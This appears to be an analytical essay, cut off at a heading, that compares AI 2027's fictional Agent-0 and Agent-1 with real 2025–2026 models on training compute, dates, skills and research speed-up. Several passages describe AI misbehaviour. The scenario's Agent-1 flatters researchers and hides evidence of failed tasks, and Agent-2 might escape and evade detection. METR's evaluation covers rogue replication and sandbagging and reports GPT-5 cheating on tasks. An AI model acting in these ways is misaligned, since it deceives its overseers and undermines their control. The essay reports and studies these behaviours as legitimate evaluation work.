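# Real frontier AI models of 2025–2026 compared with AI 2027's Agent-0 and Agent-1

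## What AI 2027 says about Agent-0 and Agent-1

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. It follows the development of artificial intelligence, a few months at a time, from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, when machines in the story outperform people at every mental task. It centers on a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which names its models Agent-0, Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. Agent-0 and Agent-1 belong to 2025 and 2026. Most of that period has now passed, so the two can be compared with the models that real companies built.

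Five people produced the scenario. One of them, the forecaster Eli Lifland, later described the division of labour in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, supplied the overall vision. He worked out the content with Lifland and with Thomas Larsen, who came from AI safety research and policy. Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, projected computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. The models' specifications are scattered across the story, its footnotes and several technical supplements, and these sources do not always agree.

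### A most likely year, not a median

In a footnote, the AI Futures Project describes the scenario as something like its authors' mode, the single most likely course of events. Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, was somewhat later. The median is later because AGI could arrive at most a few years earlier than in the scenario, but could arrive decades later.

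AI 2027 has the "superhuman coder" arriving in March 2027. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, but faster and more cheaply. The all-things-considered median forecasts in a supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), were later: 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for three professional forecasters. Several newspapers later compared the team's old modal (most likely) year with its newer medians. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team called this a mistake but conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

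Even "mode" is a slight oversimplification. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that writing down the most likely event for every month would have produced a world with too few surprises. For example, a shock with a 3% chance of happening in any given month would never appear in a list of each month's most likely events, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about one half. The team therefore included details that they considered individually unlikely.

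*AI 2027* describes its forecast through 2026, which covers Agent-0 and Agent-1, as substantially more grounded than the rest, because it comes mostly from extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. It is therefore reasonable to judge this part fairly strictly. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's first assessment of its own forecast, estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

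### The story of the models

In AI 2027, the public first sees AI agents in mid-2025. These programs carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. They are impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice. More specialised agents begin to change how programmers and researchers work.

By late 2025, OpenBrain's latest public model is Agent-0. AI 2027 uses a fictional company to avoid singling out a real one, and imagines its competitors 3–9 months behind. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, because a company that automates more of its own research increases its lead over the others. Its next model, Agent-1, is therefore good at many things and "great at helping with AI research". According to the footnotes, this is because OpenBrain prioritizes these skills, it can train the model on its own large body of code, and a computer can automatically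 check whether code works.

OpenBrain first uses Agent-1 internally, and in early 2026 it makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with the model than it would without AI assistants. By then several competing public models match or exceed Agent-0, including an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. AI 2027 leaves out the smaller releases in between for brevity, and says that OpenBrain would probably release models more often than every eight months. A real company that releases five models in a year is therefore consistent with the scenario, though the extra releases make it harder to match real models to Agent-0 and Agent-1.

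AI 2027 describes Agent-1 as having uneven skills. The model knows more facts than any person and practically every programming language, and it solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly. The training that teaches it to write code and browse the web on its own also makes it a good hacker. With PhD-level knowledge of every field and access to the web, it could give substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons, but OpenBrain assures the government that it will refuse such requests. Agent-1 is bad at even simple tasks that take many steps, such as beating a video game it has not played before. AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. A footnote gives benchmark scores for the model, including one equal to that of top human experts given eight hours on well-defined research engineering tasks.

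Agent-1 often flatters researchers instead of telling them the truth, and in a few rigged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed at a task. At the time of release, OpenBrain's security would stop only low-priority attacks from capable hacking groups. AI 2027 says China could raise its research speed by nearly 50% if it stole the model's weights (the trained parameters).

AI 2027 says very little about Agent-0. It gives the model's computing budget and public status, and one can infer that Agent-0 is no longer exceptional by early 2026, but it never lists what the model can do. The closest substitute is its description of the agents of mid-2025, for which the footnotes forecast 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Any claim that a real model "is" Agent-0 rests on this description, which is easy to meet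 because it is so thin.

Two later models mark the upper edge of the comparison. In late 2026, just as others seem to be catching up, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier to adapt to particular uses. The authors do not explain how OpenBrain makes it. (In reality developers often obtain cheap models by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.)

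Agent-2 follows in January 2027. It is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering (designing and implementing experiments). Its "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running, reaches only the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if the model escaped the company and wanted to survive, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself on them and avoid detection. OpenBrain does not release the model to the public.

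### The numbers, and where they disagree

Training compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of additions and multiplications of two numbers performed during a training run. Hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. AI 2027 uses GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as its reference point, with a training compute of 2×10^25 FLOP. The training dates and most of the totals below come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025).

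| | Agent-0 | Agent-1 | Agent-1-mini | Agent-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^27 FLOP | 4×10^27 FLOP | not given | 2×10^28 FLOP |
| Multiple of GPT-4 | 50 | 200 | not given | 1,000 |
| Training period | October 2024–May 2025 | July 2025–February 2026 | not given | April 2026–March 2027 |
| Public release | by late 2025 | early 2026 | late 2026 | withheld in early 2027 |
| Algorithmic progress at OpenBrain | not given | 1.5x in early 2026, 2x by January 2027 | not given | 3x in January 2027 |

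Dean's totals follow from a simple chain of assumptions. For Agent-1 he takes a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents, gives the leading company 9% of it, and has the company spend 40% of its share on training. That leaves about 650,000 H100-equivalents. Over eight months, at the 30% utilisation he assumes elsewhere in the supplement, they perform about 4×10^27 operations, which is his figure. (The same sum gives 1.5×10^27 for Agent-0, against the 10^27 in his table, so these numbers are good to a factor of two at best.)

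The 40% covers all of the company's training. This includes pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a network learns to predict text, and post-training, which turns that network into a useful assistant or agent. Dean splits the 2025 training budget evenly between the two. An outside estimate that covers only a real model's pre-training is therefore not comparable with 4×10^27.

Three discrepancies in these figures need to be resolved before anyone uses them. The first is the date. In the main story OpenBrain "finishes training" Agent-1 in late 2025, while Dean's run lasts until February 2026. AI 2027 partly resolves this by noting that "finishes training" has become a misnomer, since companies keep updating their models with further training. A version good enough for internal work could exist in December while the run continues. The internal date for a real counterpart can therefore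 fall anywhere from late 2025 to February 2026.

Shortly before it introduces Agent-1, AI 2027 says that OpenBrain's new datacenters will be able to train a model with 10^28 FLOP. That figure is the datacenters' capacity; a graphic on the same page labels Agent-1 itself 4×10^27, in line with Dean. According to the footnotes, the cluster amounts to 2.5 million H100-equivalents and would need 150 days to reach 10^28 FLOP. This works only if the whole cluster is devoted to that one training run, at about 31% utilisation. In Dean's account, Agent-1 uses roughly a quarter of the chips.

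The last is a simple mistake that doesn't affect the plot. The main text describes 10^28 FLOP as a thousand times more than GPT-4, but it is 500 times GPT-4's 2×10^25. Dean's supplement correctly gives a ratio of 1,000 for Agent-2, whose training run is 2×10^28 FLOP. Someone probably applied that ratio to the wrong number. This is plausible because Lifland said on AXRP that the team did much of the compute work early, moved it into the story, and could adjust the numbers afterwards.

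### The progress multiplier

AI 2027 gives Agent-1 an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5. This means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same amount of computing, or the same capability from less.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the stricter definition of the multiplier. It compares two versions of the leading project, one that uses AI to speed up its algorithmic research and one that doesn't, and neither may add significant computing power. The multiplier is the number of weeks the version without AI needs to match one week of progress by the version with it. The version without AI help may still use AI in a "static role", such as the subject of an experiment or a source of synthetic training data, but not to improve ideas or implement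 experiments. The comparison also assumes that the staff grows along its historical trend. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing people, because the hypothetical version without AI would slow down.

The multiplier covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish. It is relative to the pace of human researchers working alone. If they would have halved the cost of training a given model in a year, a multiplier of 1.5 means the halving takes eight months, but research still runs into the diminishing returns that the humans would have met later.

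And it applies to only one of the two sources of progress. The authors attribute about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power. Take a year in which OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5. It makes 78 weeks' worth of algorithmic progress in 52 weeks, while computing power grows at its ordinary rate and contributes 52 weeks' worth. With equal weights the average is 65 weeks of progress in a 52-week year, so overall progress runs at 1.25 times its normal speed:

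0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25

In AI 2027, Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, but overall AI progress only about 25% faster. Both critics and admirers of the scenario tend to miss this distinction.

The baseline for Agent-1's multiplier of 1.5 is a weak point. The main text compares OpenBrain with a company that uses no AI, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's working question instead excludes "post-2024 AIs", which seems to let the comparison group use the chatbots of 2024. Jurkovic guessed that the AI tools of 2022–2024 already made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. If Agent-1's 1.5 comes on top of that, its multiplier over no AI would be between about 1.55 and 1.95. Anyone who measures a real company's speed-up has to state which baseline they use.

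I would not call the next problem a contradiction, but it comes close.

 

Lifland and Jurkovic considered what would happen once AI agents reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. They set that level slightly above the score forecast for Agent-1. They thought such agents might make many researchers 50% more productive, but that limited computing power could mean algorithmic progress was only 15% faster. Jurkovic's range for the speed-up over 2024 was 5% to 60%. The 50% speed-up in AI 2027 is near the top of that range, even though Agent-1 is slightly weaker on the benchmark. OpenBrain builds Agent-1 specially for AI research, which may partly explain the higher figure.

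Coding uplift, the amount by which programming goes faster with AI tools, differs from the multiplier because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them and interpret the results. In the same passage, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make writing code about 100 times faster, but they still forecast a multiplier of only 5.

### Other measures and terms

METR also supplies the most common measure of how well models handle long tasks, the time horizon. By Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, a model has an R% time horizon of length T if it succeeds, on average, on R% of the tasks that take humans time T. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need ten minutes. An 80% horizon requires more reliability, so it is shorter for the same model. When the scenario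 appeared, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. AI 2027 draws on METR's finding that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months from 2024 onward.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score per model, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It is useful for judging how far one company leads another, but a single score cannot show whether a model has Agent-1's particular mixture of strengths and weaknesses.

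A base model is the network that comes out of pre-training. A company can make several released models from one base model, so a new name or version number does not imply a new large training run. A system card is the developer's report on a model's capabilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. System cards often contain the only public evidence on a model's abilities in hacking and biology and on how the developer uses it in its own research, but this evidence comes from a company describing its own product.

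### Five tests for a real counterpart

The comparison with real models uses five tests: scale, date, skills, lead over rivals and effect on AI research.

Total training compute, over all stages, is 10^27 FLOP for Agent-0 and 4×10^27 FLOP for Agent-1. Companies seldom publish such totals, and Dean's figures are rough, so a real model within about a factor of two should count as a match in compute.

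If real models keep pace with AI 2027, a counterpart of Agent-0 should be on public sale by late 2025. A counterpart of Agent-1 should be in internal use from around the end of 2025 and released publicly in early 2026. AI 2027 notes that companies often hold a finished model for a few months, partly to test it for dangers, so the public release date alone can make a company look further behind the scenario than it is.

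The skills test has to include Agent-1's weaknesses. A model that codes and hacks like Agent-1 but also handles long, unfamiliar tasks with ease is beyond Agent-1 and should be compared with Agent-2. Agent-1 also improves during 2026 because OpenBrain keeps training it, and by January 2027 its latest version doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. A real model from autumn 2026 could therefore resemble a late version of Agent-1 even if it did not match Agent-1 in the spring.

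To match OpenBrain's lead in AI 2027, a company must be 3–9 months ahead of its rivals. If two or three companies release equally strong systems within weeks of one another, none of them has that lead, however capable its system is.

The effect on AI research deserves the most weight because the scenario's events after 2026 all depend on it. The standard for comparison is AI 2027's multiplier of 1.5 on the whole company's algorithmic progress in early 2026. Surveys of how much faster engineers feel and counts of how much code a model writes are evidence about coding uplift, but inferring a multiplier on algorithmic progress from them requires further argument.

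## The size of the real training runs

The largest training runs for which outsiders have usable estimates used between a fifth and three-fifths of Agent-0's 10^27 FLOP. None came near Agent-1's 4×10^27. These runs all produced models released in 2025, and outsiders have very little evidence about how much compute went into training the strongest models of 2026. Companies had roughly as much hardware as AI 2027 forecast, but they seem to have used much less of it on any single model than the forecast assumed.

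### How outsiders estimate a training run

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so others estimate it. If they know something about the hardware, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the run achieved (its utilisation) and the run's length in seconds. If they instead know the model's parameter count and how many tokens it was trained on, they use the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word).

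The rule of thumb works well for open-weight models. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was pre-trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is 3.3×10^24 FLOP, close to the 3×10^24 given in *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. For most closed models neither number is public, so estimates usually start from the hardware.

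Grok 3, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in February 2025, is the closed model whose training compute is easiest to estimate. xAI trained it at one site in Memphis, Colossus 1, which Epoch AI records as having 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 by mid-February. An average of 150,000 H100-equivalents running for three months at 40% utilisation would perform 4.7×10^26 operations, close to the estimate of about 4.6×10^26 in Epoch AI's database of models. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because outsiders have to guess the length of the run and its utilisation. The same chips running for two and a half months at 30% would perform only 3×10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok 3 as the first model in its data above 10^26.

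Grok 4 followed in July 2025, with an estimated training compute of about 5×10^26 FLOP. xAI presented it as having the same pre-training compute as Grok 3 but far more reinforcement learning, so the gap between the two depends mostly on how one counts the reinforcement learning.

The compute used for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is harder to estimate. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the run needed more compute than any one cluster had and was "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times GPT-4's compute would be 2×10^26 FLOP, and tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses the same ratio. Dean guessed that OpenAI made one pre-training run of about 3×10^26 FLOP in 2024, using 100,000 H100s for four months, and this was presumably GPT-4.5. The LessWrong discussion puts the compute for DeepSeek's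 R1 at 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5's, which implies 3–6×10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5.

Cost estimates don't narrow this down much. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of Grok 4 at about $500 million and that of GPT-4.5 at probably slightly less, but a worked example in the same article uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Share of Agent-0's | Share of Agent-1's |
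|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2–6×10^26 FLOP | 20–60% | 5–15% |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about 4.6×10^26 FLOP | 46% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5×10^26 FLOP | 50% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | unknown | unknown |

Allowing the same factor of two as earlier, a training run needs at least 5×10^26 FLOP to match Agent-0 and 2×10^27 FLOP to match Agent-1. Grok 4 is right around the minimum for Agent-0, Grok 3 is just under it, and GPT-4.5 probably falls short too.

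AI 2027 projected faster growth in the largest training runs than the historical trend. In its 2025 projection, Epoch AI assumed that these runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, as they had before. Starting from Grok 3, that trend reaches 4×10^27 FLOP around July 2026, five months after Dean's Agent-1 run ends.

### Why GPT-5 was probably a smaller run

Until 2025, each whole-numbered GPT model used about 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if it had kept to the pattern, the same as Agent-0's total. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

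The reason is post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found effective ways to train "reasoning models" by reinforcement learning, in which the model works through many problems at length and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers had previously used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Tripling post-training therefore added little to the total cost, and it helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques give the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, post-training costs $2 million either way, but the new techniques cut the cost of pre-training from $200 million to $20 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough figure that is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

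That explains how OpenAI could build a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5, which might have produced something better still. Epoch AI says OpenAI didn't have time. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments and a large stock of good tasks, and it is slower on a large model because the model has to work through every practice task. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and he called this a "big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

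I find this account plausible, but it is an outsider's inference about OpenAI's reasons, and it covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 counting the experiments behind it, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

GPT-5 may not have had a new base model. The AI Futures Project thinks that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably different continuations of one base model, and notes that outsiders generally guess this but OpenAI has not confirmed it. It supports this view by quoting a claim that OpenAI had completed no successful full-scale pre-training run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. The words "broadly deployed" presumably exclude GPT-4.5, which was expensive and short-lived.

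If the guess is right, much of GPT-5's training compute was used before May 2024. Epoch AI counts models by distinct pre-training runs, so it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which was built on V3, as one model. By that rule, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 would also be one model, though they were released 18 months apart.

### What reinforcement learning does to the count

An estimate of pre-training compute is no longer close enough to a model's total, as it was when pre-training used most of the compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months.

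Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. The model spends much of its time generating attempts one token after another, which leaves the processors waiting for data from memory. Dean assumes 35% utilisation in pre-training and 20% in post-training. On his figures, 100,000 H100s perform about 2.8×10^26 operations in three months of pre-training and 1.6×10^26 in three months of reinforcement learning. Running the chips costs the same in both cases, so reinforcement learning makes up a larger share of training when measured in money or chip-hours than when measured in operations.

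A developer may use a large model to write synthetic training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. Dean puts synthetic data in a separate budget, half the size of the training budget in 2025, so Agent-1's 4×10^27 excludes it. For a fair comparison, the real totals must exclude it too.

### Enough chips, smaller runs

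In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that no leading AI company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's. It said this estimate had "extremely wide uncertainty", since companies disclose so little that a larger run is hard to rule out. It found that compute was otherwise growing mostly on pace with AI 2027's scenario.

Dean's assumptions for Agent-1, written as a single product, help to show where a run of that size went missing:

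18,000,000 H100-equivalents × 9% × 40% × 10^15 FLOP per second × 30% × 2.1×10^7 seconds ≈ 4×10^27 FLOP

The last factor is eight months. Most of the others held up well. For the world's stock of chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* finds that the world stock tripled that year, while Dean forecast that it would roughly double.

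The 9% share forecast for the leading company comes to 1.62 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates equals 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The forecast was close, although OpenAI reached this capacity only at the end of the year, so its average over Dean's eight months was probably somewhat lower.

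Dean's assumption that OpenAI spent 40% of its 2024 compute on training runs and only 4% on research experiments looks much weaker. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes from press reports that most of the compute went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving customers. If a company with OpenBrain's chips used 10% of them for training, it would get 10^27 FLOP, a quarter of Agent-1's total. If it trained several models, each would get less.

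OpenBrain's 2.5 million H100-equivalents are spread across a network of datacenters drawing 2 GW, so they should be compared with a company's whole fleet. OpenAI's fleet nearly matches that power at 1.9 GW but has about 30% fewer H100-equivalents. OpenAI also rents its capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and others and uses a good part of it to serve customers, so it may not have been able to train a single model on all those chips.

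The largest single site at the end of 2025 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. It had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, less than a fifth of the 2.5 million in OpenBrain's network. The 650,000 that Dean gives to Agent-1's training would not have fitted on any one site before March 2026. A developer can spread a run over several clusters, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, but this makes the engineering harder.

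### How long Agent-1 would take on the largest sites

By late 2026 a single site could train Agent-1 in a few months. Which site is largest depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, ranks New Carlisle first at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW. Epoch AI's general page on data centers instead lists Colossus 2 as the largest by power. Colossus 2 has more computing capacity because New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's latest chips.

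According to Dean's supplement, an Nvidia B200 draws 1,700 watts and performs 2.5×10^15 operations per second. Colossus 2's 946 MW would power about 556,000 of these chips, with a combined peak of 1.4×10^21 operations per second. At 30% utilisation, they would take about 9.6 million seconds, or roughly 110 days, to perform 4×10^27 FLOP.

This assumes that the site contains only B200s, that they all work on one model without interruption, and that they use 16-bit arithmetic, as in Dean's totals. It also uses his rather low figure for power per chip. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site has 1.11 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth fewer than the B200 sum implies, because it allows more power per chip for the rest of the server and other equipment. With that count, the run would take about 139 days.

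The table repeats the calculation for the three largest sites, using Epoch AI's estimates of their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives the figures for New Carlisle and for Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle equips for OpenAI.

| Site | Power | H100-equivalents | Time for 4×10^27 FLOP at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 139 days |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 151 days |
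| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 189 days |

Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. That uncertainty alone means the 110 days could be anywhere from 80 to 155. Operators also don't usually give a whole site to one run. For example, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2.

### The closed models of 2026

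Anthropic's Claude Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 are the obvious candidates for a run of Agent-1's size. Their developers have not published training totals, and the AI Futures Project made its judgement before any of the three was public. Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that "GPT-6" would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, but no published total confirms this. Epoch expected easy gains from post-training to run out and noted that OpenAI was adding hardware, though it said problems such as a shortage of good text or of practice tasks for reinforcement learning could prevent the increase.

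The available hardware gives a rough idea of how large the training runs could have been. According to Epoch AI, New Carlisle had about 300,000 H100-equivalents from late June to late December 2025. If Anthropic had used the entire site for one model during those six months, at 30% utilisation, the run would have reached 1.4×10^27 FLOP. Adding the 200,000 H100-equivalents at an Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also used, would bring the total to 2.4×10^27. For OpenAI, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta had 370,000 from October 2025, enough for 2.3×10^27 FLOP in eight months. Google spreads its chips over more than a dozen sites, so a similar calculation for Gemini 4 would be of very little use.

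These amounts assume the companies used those sites for nothing else, so the real runs may have been several times smaller. They show only that a training run within a factor of two of Agent-1's was physically possible for a model released in 2026.

Mythos is rumoured online to have 10 trillion parameters, and Elon Musk has claimed that Anthropic's Opus has 5 trillion. Anthropic has confirmed neither figure. Even a correct count would not be enough to calculate the training compute, because large models typically use only a fraction of their parameters for each token and the number of training tokens is unknown. If Mythos does have 10 trillion parameters and uses an eighth of them at a time, pre-training on 50 trillion tokens would take about 3.8×10^26 FLOP, similar to GPT-4.5. To reach 4×10^27 FLOP in pre-training alone, Anthropic would need over 500 trillion tokens, around 35 times what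 DeepSeek used for R1. People who cite the rumour as evidence of an Agent-1-sized run are therefore also guessing, without saying so, about the amount of data or reinforcement learning.

### Whether scale is a fair test

Ranking models by training compute can put them in the wrong order. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it at coding and many other useful tasks. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, or under 6×10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat its rivals on benchmarks.

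Extra compute still improved models. tmychow fitted a line through eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They appeared within eight months of one another, so differences in compute explain most of the differences between them. GPT-4.5 matched or slightly beat the score that this line predicts for it. OpenAI therefore got roughly the improvement it should have expected from ten times the compute, though it could get more improvement for its money elsewhere.

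This is consistent with AI 2027, which attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms. Its compute figures are a forecast of how a company would reach Agent-1's abilities. A company that reached those abilities with less compute could speed up its research just as much.

The test is still worth keeping because a company that reached Agent-1's level with a tenth of the compute could next apply the same methods to a run ten times larger, on hardware it already has or has ordered. Epoch AI similarly warns that growth in training runs could return quickly because datacenter construction never slowed. A small run in 2026 could therefore make progress in 2027 faster than in the scenario, if the methods still work at the larger size. OpenAI had difficulty with this in GPT-4.5, which is a reason for some doubt.

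I would give scale the least weight of the five tests for choosing a counterpart. It can help decide between two models with similar skills, but I wouldn't rule out a model that otherwise fits Agent-1 just because its developer trained it on only 5×10^26 FLOP.

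## GPT-5, Claude 4 and Claude 4.5 as counterparts of Agent-0

GPT-5 fits Agent-0's place in AI 2027 better than any other model of 2025. OpenAI released it on 7 August, and GPT-5 and its updates were the company's main public models for the rest of the year. The other serious candidate is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November and which was better at long programming tasks. Neither match is strong evidence for the forecast, because AI 2027's sparse description of Agent-0 would fit almost any leading model of late 2025.

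### GPT-5 and its reception

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. The router chooses based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools the task needs, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training it on signals such as when users switch models by hand. Users who reach their usage limit get smaller versions of both models.

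The name "GPT-5" is slightly ambiguous because it can refer to either a reasoning model or a faster one. METR, for example, tested the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, while a typical ChatGPT user often got answers from the faster one.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, compared with 74.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. These scores don't show which model was better, because OpenAI ran only 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23, its score would have been about 71.5%.

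OpenAI claimed larger improvements in reliability, all based on its own tests. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's answers were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error than those of o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a sample of conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI classified 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses as deceptive, down from 4.8% for o3.

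GPT-5 had a mixed reception. OpenAI had made it the default in ChatGPT, replacing five older models at once, and many users missed GPT-4o in particular. The company soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

GPT-5's lukewarm reception is consistent with its being a counterpart of Agent-0. In the AI Futures Project's story, the mainstream view is still "maybe the hype will blow over" until late 2026, around the release of Agent-1-mini. The price fits less well, because the best agents of 2025 cost hundreds of dollars a month in AI 2027, while OpenAI gave even free users some access to GPT-5. The Decoder noted that this was the first time free users could try a reasoning model. Only GPT-5 pro, which reasons for longer, was reserved for the most expensive subscriptions.

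### METR's report on GPT-5

METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release and looked at two main dangers, that AI might automate AI research and that a model might undergo "rogue replication", in which it acquires computing resources and keeps itself running without human control. METR concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to cause either. It restated this conclusion in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025.

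METR used a very high threshold for research automation, asking whether AI could make researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it. It argued that this would require almost fully automating engineering. Checking AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it without AI, at least in some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would leave almost no time for checking.

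METR's threshold is a tenfold speedup of researchers, which isn't quite the same measure as AI 2027's progress multiplier. But the multipliers of Agent-1 (1.5) and Agent-2 (3) are both far below ten, so a model could speed up research as much as either and still fall under the threshold. The finding on GPT-5 is therefore reassuring about runaway automation, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 corresponds to Agent-0 or Agent-1.

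Besides test scores, METR based its conclusion on GPT-5's reasoning and on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, which asked, for example, whether training had given the model an incentive to hide its abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the reasoning suggested that GPT-5 was not deliberately underperforming, but it also revealed many cases of cheating on tasks. The checklist is useful only if OpenAI answered accurately. METR says it did not verify the equivalent answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on that model before publication.

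METR found that agents, including GPT-5, generally did better on software benchmarks than in messier real settings. For example, agents could solve many hour-long coding tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. They closely resemble the "stumbling agents" that AI 2027 places in mid-2025.

### Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

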